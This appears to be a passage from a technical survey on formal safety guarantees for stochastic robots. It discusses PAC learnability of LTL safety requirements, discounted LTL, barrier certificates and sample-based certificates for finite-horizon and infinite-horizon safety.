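On the real robot, a longer look-ahead wasn't always better. On flat ground, λ = 0.5, which looks two steps ahead on average, gave slightly earlier warnings than λ = 0.99 and missed slightly fewer dangerous states. Chen and colleagues suggest that long-range predictions learned in simulation are less reliable when the robot's own sensors are noisy. The long look-ahead kept its advantage in the tests with balls, which moved smoothly and were tracked by a motion-capture system. Even there, the value wrongly indicated safety for nearly a third of the states that ended in failure.

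The method also replaces the discount with recorded runs of limited length, and the update depends on them more and more as λ approaches 1. Chen and colleagues sampled look-aheads of at most 200 steps and assumed, when scoring the results, that a robot still safe at the end of a run would stay safe forever. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold. A robot that would have fallen a minute after the recording stopped counts as safe in the data for every choice of λ.

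## When can an unbounded guarantee be learned from data?

Every recorded run ends, so records alone can't show that a robot will stay safe for ever. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin build the strongest argument for bounding a safety claim on this fact. They prove that a requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL) has a PAC learning algorithm only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run meets it. "No collision in the first 100 rounds" is finitary, but "never collide" is not, because a robot that has been safe for a million rounds can still collide in the next one. "Eventually reach the charger" is not finitary either, because a robot that has not arrived yet may still arrive later.

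### Two warehouses that look the same

The proof compares two environments that a learner may be unable to tell apart. Suppose a robot must try one of two doors in each round. Both doors stick, and each opens with probability p per attempt. In warehouse A, door 1 leads to a parking bay, where the robot stays safe forever, and door 2 leads to a stairwell, where it falls. In warehouse B, the destinations are swapped. A robot that always tries the door to the parking bay never falls, while one that always tries the door to the stairwell is certain to fall eventually.

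Until a door opens, both warehouses produce the same data, so the learner has no basis for choosing a different policy in each. A door eventually opens under any policy, and the space behind it is safe in exactly one of the warehouses. The policy's probabilities of staying safe in A and in B therefore add up to 1. The best possible probability is 1 in each, so no policy can come within 0.1 of the best in both. A learner that has not seen a door open will therefore succeed at most half the time in at least one of the warehouses.

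After N attempts, the probability that no door has opened is at least (1 − p)^N. If the learner may fail with probability at most α, it needs

N ≥ log(2α) / log(1 − p).

For α = 0.05, this is about 2,300 attempts if p is 1 in 1,000 and 2.3 billion if p is 1 in a billion. The numbers of states and actions, the margin of error and the confidence level are the same in both cases, so no number of attempts calculated from them alone is enough for every p. The learner could keep trying until a door opens, but there would be no way to calculate in advance how long that would take.

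Yang, Littman and Carbin let the learner sample the outcome of any action in any state without first having to reach that state. Real robots lack this freedom, so the impossibility result applies to them too. The proof covers every non-finitary requirement because each has a run that can repeat itself for any length of time while a later event could still change the verdict. The repeating part corresponds to the wait at the doors, and the two verdicts correspond to what is behind them. For finitary requirements, an existing PAC algorithm for finite-horizon rewards is sufficient.

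The three authors also ran several published algorithms on a problem like the two-door problem, for values of p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples the algorithms needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time kept rising as p fell.

The theorem concerns guarantees that must work in every environment, so an owner who already knows something about this one may still be able to learn a guarantee. Suppose the owner knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. After about 3,000 rounds in the corridor without a collision, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence that a collision there is impossible. Without that knowledge, the same records are compatible with a p_∞ of 1. Yang, Littman and Carbin cite a 2014 algorithm that relies on such a known minimum. Nobody knows how rare the rarest possible forklift accident is, so no such minimum is available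 for forklifts.

### Learning a discounted requirement

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of LTL in which every operator that refers to the future has a discount factor below 1. In this logic, "always safe" has the same score as in de Alfaro's discounted safety, with an average of 1 − p_γ. Alur and colleagues prove that every requirement in the logic is PAC learnable, even if the learner knows nothing about the transition probabilities.

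The proof replaces the requirement with a finitary one. If two runs agree for the first log ε / log γ steps, where γ is the largest discount factor in the requirement, their scores differ by at most ε. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 459 rounds, or a little over three days. The learner ignores everything after round 459 and solves the resulting finite problem with an existing PAC algorithm. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because discounting makes the requirement finitary, up to a small error.

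The two-door example shows the drawback of discounting. If p is one in a million and γ = 0.99, a robot that always tries the wrong door scores 0.9999, although it is certain to fall eventually. The problem becomes learnable because the learner no longer has to find the right door. Alur and colleagues use a similar example and consider this robustness an advantage.

Discounting also changes what a combined requirement means. "Always stay behind the line, and eventually cross it" is a contradiction in ordinary LTL, so no policy can satisfy it. In the discounted logic with γ = 0.99, a robot can score nearly 0.5 by staying behind the line for 69 rounds and then crossing it.

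If a requirement contains several different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In one example, the agent has to remember how long it waited in the first state to know how long to stay in the second. Alur and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can compute an optimal policy for such requirements, even when the model is known. With a single discount factor, finite memory is enough, and they show how to convert the requirement into ordinary discounted rewards. The method in the general learning proof is also impractical, because it includes the entire history of labels in the state, and 459 rounds of a single yes-or-no label have more than 10^138 possible histories.

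### What staying safe for ever requires

Tkachev and Abate show what an unbounded safety guarantee requires in a large class of systems. They assume that the safe set is compact, which for quantities such as position and speed means that it is bounded and includes its edges. They also assume that the process is weakly continuous, meaning that a small change in the current state has only a small effect on the average of any bounded continuous function of the next state. Under these conditions, the probability of staying safe for ever is zero from every starting state unless the safe set contains an absorbing set.

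*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) gives a short proof. Let u(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from state x. The perturbation argument at the start used the fact that u is either zero everywhere or has values arbitrarily close to 1. Compactness and continuity ensure that u attains a maximum, so if u is not zero everywhere, some state has u = 1. At any safe state, u equals the average of u over the next state, with unsafe states counted as 0. Since u never exceeds 1, this average can be 1 only if the next state has u = 1 with probability 1. The states with u = 1 therefore form an absorbing set.

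The compactness condition matters for systems that keep learning. Suppose a robot improves with experience, so that its chance of a collision in round k is 1/(k + 1)², which is 1/4 in the first round and 1/9 in the second. The robot is never free of risk, so there is no absorbing set, yet it stays safe forever with probability 1/2. The theorem does not apply because the robot's experience is part of its state and grows without limit.

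The theorem also explains why systems with unbounded noise, such as those described earlier, eventually fail: in most physical models, the noise leaves no absorbing set. Suppose a robot follows the middle of an aisle with a painted line one metre away on either side. Every second, its controller halves its distance from the middle, and then a random push d moves it sideways. If x is its distance to the right of the middle, its next position is

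x′ = 0.5x + d.

If the pushes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a push of more than a metre has a probability of about 1.5 × 10^−23. From anywhere in the aisle, the chance of crossing a line in the next second is at least that high, so p_∞ is 1. But the probability of crossing a line within a year, starting from the middle, is below 2 in 10 billion. A much worse controller would also have a p_∞ of 1, so in this model we need a bounded claim to distinguish the two.

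Suppose that no push can exceed half a metre. Cutting off the normal distribution there changes the probability of any next-step event by less than one in a million. But a robot on the line can then reach at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 metre, which is the line itself, so it never crosses and p_∞ is 0. The owner could tell the two noise models apart only by observing a push of more than half a metre, which would take about 1.7 million pushes on average even if the normal model were right.

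### Barrier certificates

A verifier can put an upper limit on p_∞ without computing it by finding a function called a barrier certificate. Lavaei and colleagues explain that a suitable level set of this function separates the unsafe region from the system's runs with at least some minimum probability. The method needs no grid of cells, but failing to find a certificate does not show whether the system is safe.

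The certificate B assigns a number to every state and has to meet two conditions.

- B is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of B at the next step is no larger than its current value.

A quantity that never increases on average, such as B, is called a supermartingale. If we stop the process at the first failure or after N steps, whichever comes first, the expected value of B at that point is therefore at most its starting value B(x). B is at least 1 in the runs that failed and at least 0 in the others, so its expected value is also at least p_N. Hence p_N ≤ B(x) for every N, and therefore p_∞ ≤ B(x).

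In the trial described earlier, a robot on the shortcut collides with probability 0.001 per round and moves permanently to the safe corridor with probability 0.009. Let B be 1 for a collided robot, 0 for one in the corridor and 0.1 for one on the shortcut. From the shortcut, the expected next value is

0.001 × 1 + 0.009 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.1,

so B meets the second condition and p_∞ is at most 0.1, which matches the exact value found earlier.

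A c-martingale may increase by up to c per step on average. The same argument then gives

p_N ≤ B(x) + cN,

which limits p_N for a fixed horizon but becomes vacuous as N grows.

If B lies between 0 and 1 and the transition model is off by at most δ, the true expected next value of B is at most δ higher than the modelled one, so a supermartingale in the model is a c-martingale in the real system, with c = δ. In the trial, the bound on p_N becomes 0.1 + Nδ, and the Nδ term is the same as in the coupling argument.

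The owner can avoid some of this by building slack into B. If B is 0.11 on the shortcut, its expected next value is 0.1099, and this drop of 0.0001 is enough to cover a model error of δ = 0.0001 there. If the owner also knows that the corridor has no gap, p_∞ is at most 0.11 in reality as well.

That knowledge about the corridor is essential, because no useful certificate can have slack in every safe state. If B fell by at least δ on average in every safe state, the robot could survive for at most B(x)/δ steps on average before B ran out. The robot would then be certain to fail, so B(x) would have to be at least 1. Any useful certificate therefore has some region where B cannot keep falling, and the owner needs another reason to believe that the robot won't leave that region.

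Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) encountered the same limit when they learned c-martingales from samples in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. They replaced the unknown expected value with a sample average and added a margin of 0.01 for sampling error. In a two-dimensional example, the learned certificate had c = 0.0107, compared with 0.0007 when they used the true distribution. More data allows a smaller margin, but c can never be smaller than the margin, because B can't fall on average from the state where it is lowest. This method therefore never produces a supermartingale from a finite sample.

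For general nonlinear systems, they prove this learned certificate valid for only one step, because the confidence level applies to each state separately, not to all states at once. Even if the certificate held for more steps, a c of 0.0107 would make the bound vacuous after 93 steps.

### Certifying k steps from samples

Another method in the same paper does cover several steps. The next state is f(x, d), where x is the current state and d is a random disturbance, such as the sideways push in the aisle. Wu and colleagues assume that f is continuous and that engineers know it exactly. The engineers do not know the distribution of d, but they have independent samples from it.

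The verifier looks for a function h that is at most 0 outside the safe set. For every safe state and every sampled disturbance, the value of h at the next state must be at least 0.99 times its current value. If h starts positive, it therefore stays positive under these disturbances, and the system stays safe. In the experiments, h is a polynomial, and the verifier finds its coefficients by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation.

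The remaining problem is disturbances that are not in the sample. Each sampled disturbance imposes a condition on the coefficients that covers all safe states at once. A standard result for this "scenario approach" gives the number of samples needed if h has m coefficients and depends linearly on them:

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/α) + m).

With this many samples and confidence 1 − α, a new disturbance keeps h positive with probability at least 1 − ε from every certified state. The system therefore stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k.

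In a two-dimensional example, Wu and colleagues used a polynomial of degree 4, which has 15 coefficients. For ε = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, the formula requires about 4,400 samples. The method certified 65% of the safe set, with a probability of at least 0.951 of staying safe for five steps. A method that allows for every possible disturbance found no certificate with polynomials of degree 4 or 6, and with degree 8 it certified 45% of the safe set. However, the states in that 45% are safe forever, which the sampled method can't guarantee.

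Guaranteeing 99% safety over 1,000 steps with the same polynomial requires an ε of about 0.00001, and therefore about 4.4 million samples. The number of samples grows in proportion to the horizon, as it did for the robot that recorded no collisions.

### Certifying all time

The paper on infinite-time guarantees keeps the known f and also assumes that the disturbances come from a known compact set D and that their distribution has full support on D. Full support means that disturbances arbitrarily close to any point of D have positive probability, though that probability may be tiny.

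Wu and colleagues use this assumption to strengthen the absorbing-set theorem. They show that a system can have a positive probability of staying safe forever from some state only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which no disturbance in D can make the system leave. The closed absorbing set found earlier is such a set. If some disturbance in D could take the system out of it, all sufficiently similar disturbances would do the same because f is continuous, and full support gives them positive probability. But the system leaves an absorbing set with probability zero. To find a robust invariant set, an engineer therefore needs to know only which disturbances are possible, not how likely they are.

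The certification has two stages. The first uses only f and D, not samples, to find a robust invariant set S inside the safe set. The second uses samples to bound the probability that the system fails before reaching S.

For the second stage, the verifier looks for a function h that is at most 0 outside the safe set and grows by a factor g > 1 at every step until the system reaches S. Let H be the largest value of h in the part of the safe set outside S. A run that starts with h at least β can't keep growing for long without exceeding H, so it must reach S within

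K = ⌊log(H/β) / log g⌋ + 1

steps, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The verifier checks the growth condition only for the sampled disturbances, and the scenario formula again makes it hold at each step with probability at least 1 − ε. The system therefore reaches S safely with probability at least (1 − ε)^K and then stays there for ever. With confidence 1 − α,

p_∞ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^K.

The exponent K is the number of steps the system needs to reach S, and it does not depend on how long the system runs afterwards.

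In the paper's first example, the safe set is a disc of radius 1. Each step multiplies the distance r from the centre by |0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d|, where d lies between −1 and 1 but is almost always close to 0. The largest robust invariant set is a smaller disc that covers 10% of the safe set. With ε = 0.03 and 1,528 samples, the method certified 87% of the safe set, but the guarantees are weaker farther from the centre. The probability of staying safe forever is at least 0.97 where K is 1, 0.86 where K is 5 and 0.63 where K is 15.

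The table compares the two methods at ε = 0.03 for a start 0.45 from the centre, where K is 2.

| Horizon | Probability of staying safe, k-step method | Probability of staying safe, all-time method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | at least 0.94 | at least 0.94 |
| 10 steps | at least 0.74 | at least 0.94 |
| 100 steps | at least 0.048 | at least 0.94 |
| 1,000 steps | at least 6 × 10^−14 | at least 0.94 |
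| Unlimited | at least 0 (vacuous) | at least 0.94 |

Wu and colleagues tested the method on nine systems with up to six dimensions. The main calculations used 306 to 2,394 samples, depending on ε and the number of coefficients, plus an equal number to set up the optimisation. In every system, the region with at least an 80% probability of staying safe for ever was larger than the robust invariant set. These regions covered 19% to 98% of the safe set, compared with 6.5% to 67% for the invariant sets. They also simulated 1,000-step runs of one system, and the share that stayed safe was above the certified minimum. These simulations support the calculation for the first 1,000 steps, but they can't test the claim about later steps.

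A guarantee close to certainty takes more data. Limiting p_∞ to 1% would take about 68,000 samples if K stayed at 15. The extra samples also add conditions that h must meet, which tends to shrink the certified region and lengthens the calculation.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns guarantees that must hold in every environment. Here, the samples cover only the K steps before the system reaches S. The guarantee for later steps follows from f and D, which the engineers assume.

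### When the assumed disturbances are too small

In the aisle example, suppose the engineers assume that no push exceeds 40 centimetres. A robot on the line then moves to at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 metres from the middle, so the whole aisle is a robust invariant set and p_∞ is 0. If the largest pushes are actually 50 centimetres, the assumption is wrong but the conclusion still holds, because the robot can reach the line but not cross it.

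If pushes can reach 60 centimetres, no invariant set remains. The robot could move from the rightmost position b in such a set to 0.5b + 0.6. For the robot to stay in the set, 0.5b + 0.6 must be no greater than b, so b must be at least 1.2 metres, which is beyond the line. By the theorem, p_∞ is then 1 from every position in the aisle, however rare pushes of more than half a metre are.

The damage within a fixed horizon is limited. Let q be the probability that a disturbance falls outside the assumed set in a given step. The probability that this happens at all within N steps is at most Nq, so for N of at least K,

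p_N ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^K + Nq.

The certificate now holds for a fixed horizon instead of for all time. Its bound on the failure probability grows by q with each step, just as the bound from a c-martingale grows by a constant amount per step.

The samples can't show that q is zero. The main example used 3,056 samples in total. Even if all of them lie inside the assumed set, q could still be about 0.001 at 95% confidence, which would add 0.1 to the failure bound within 100 steps. Without the assumption about D, these data would therefore support a useful guarantee for only about 100 steps.

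Basing D on the largest disturbance in the records can produce a false guarantee, as the same example shows. The true D runs from −1 to 1, but a sample of 1,528 has about a 98% chance of containing nothing beyond ±0.3. An engineer who set D to ±0.3 would find that the entire disc is invariant and certify p_∞ = 0 everywhere, even though a system that starts at the edge has about a 1 in 10 million chance of leaving in the first step.

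That error is small because disturbances in this system shrink as it approaches the centre and have no effect there, so the centre is invariant for any D. In the aisle, pushes are as strong in the middle as near the lines, so a similar mistake about the largest push can change p_∞ from 0 to 1.

Choosing D too large is safer than choosing it too small. A set that the system can't leave under a wide range of disturbances is also invariant under the smaller range that occurs. Full support is needed only for the converse, that p_∞ is 1 when there is no robust invariant set. If real pushes never exceed 40 centimetres but the engineers allow for 60, they will find no invariant set and can't certify an aisle that is safe for ever.

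Engineers can handle some errors in f the same way. If the robot's next position is never more than 5 centimetres from the one that f predicts, they can add 5 centimetres to the largest push. An assumed maximum of 40 centimetres becomes 45, which is still below 50, so p_∞ remains 0. This doesn't work for a per-step model error δ in total variation, because such an error allows a jump of any length with probability δ. To cover those jumps, D would have to include pushes that carry the robot over the line from anywhere in the aisle, so no robust invariant set would exist.
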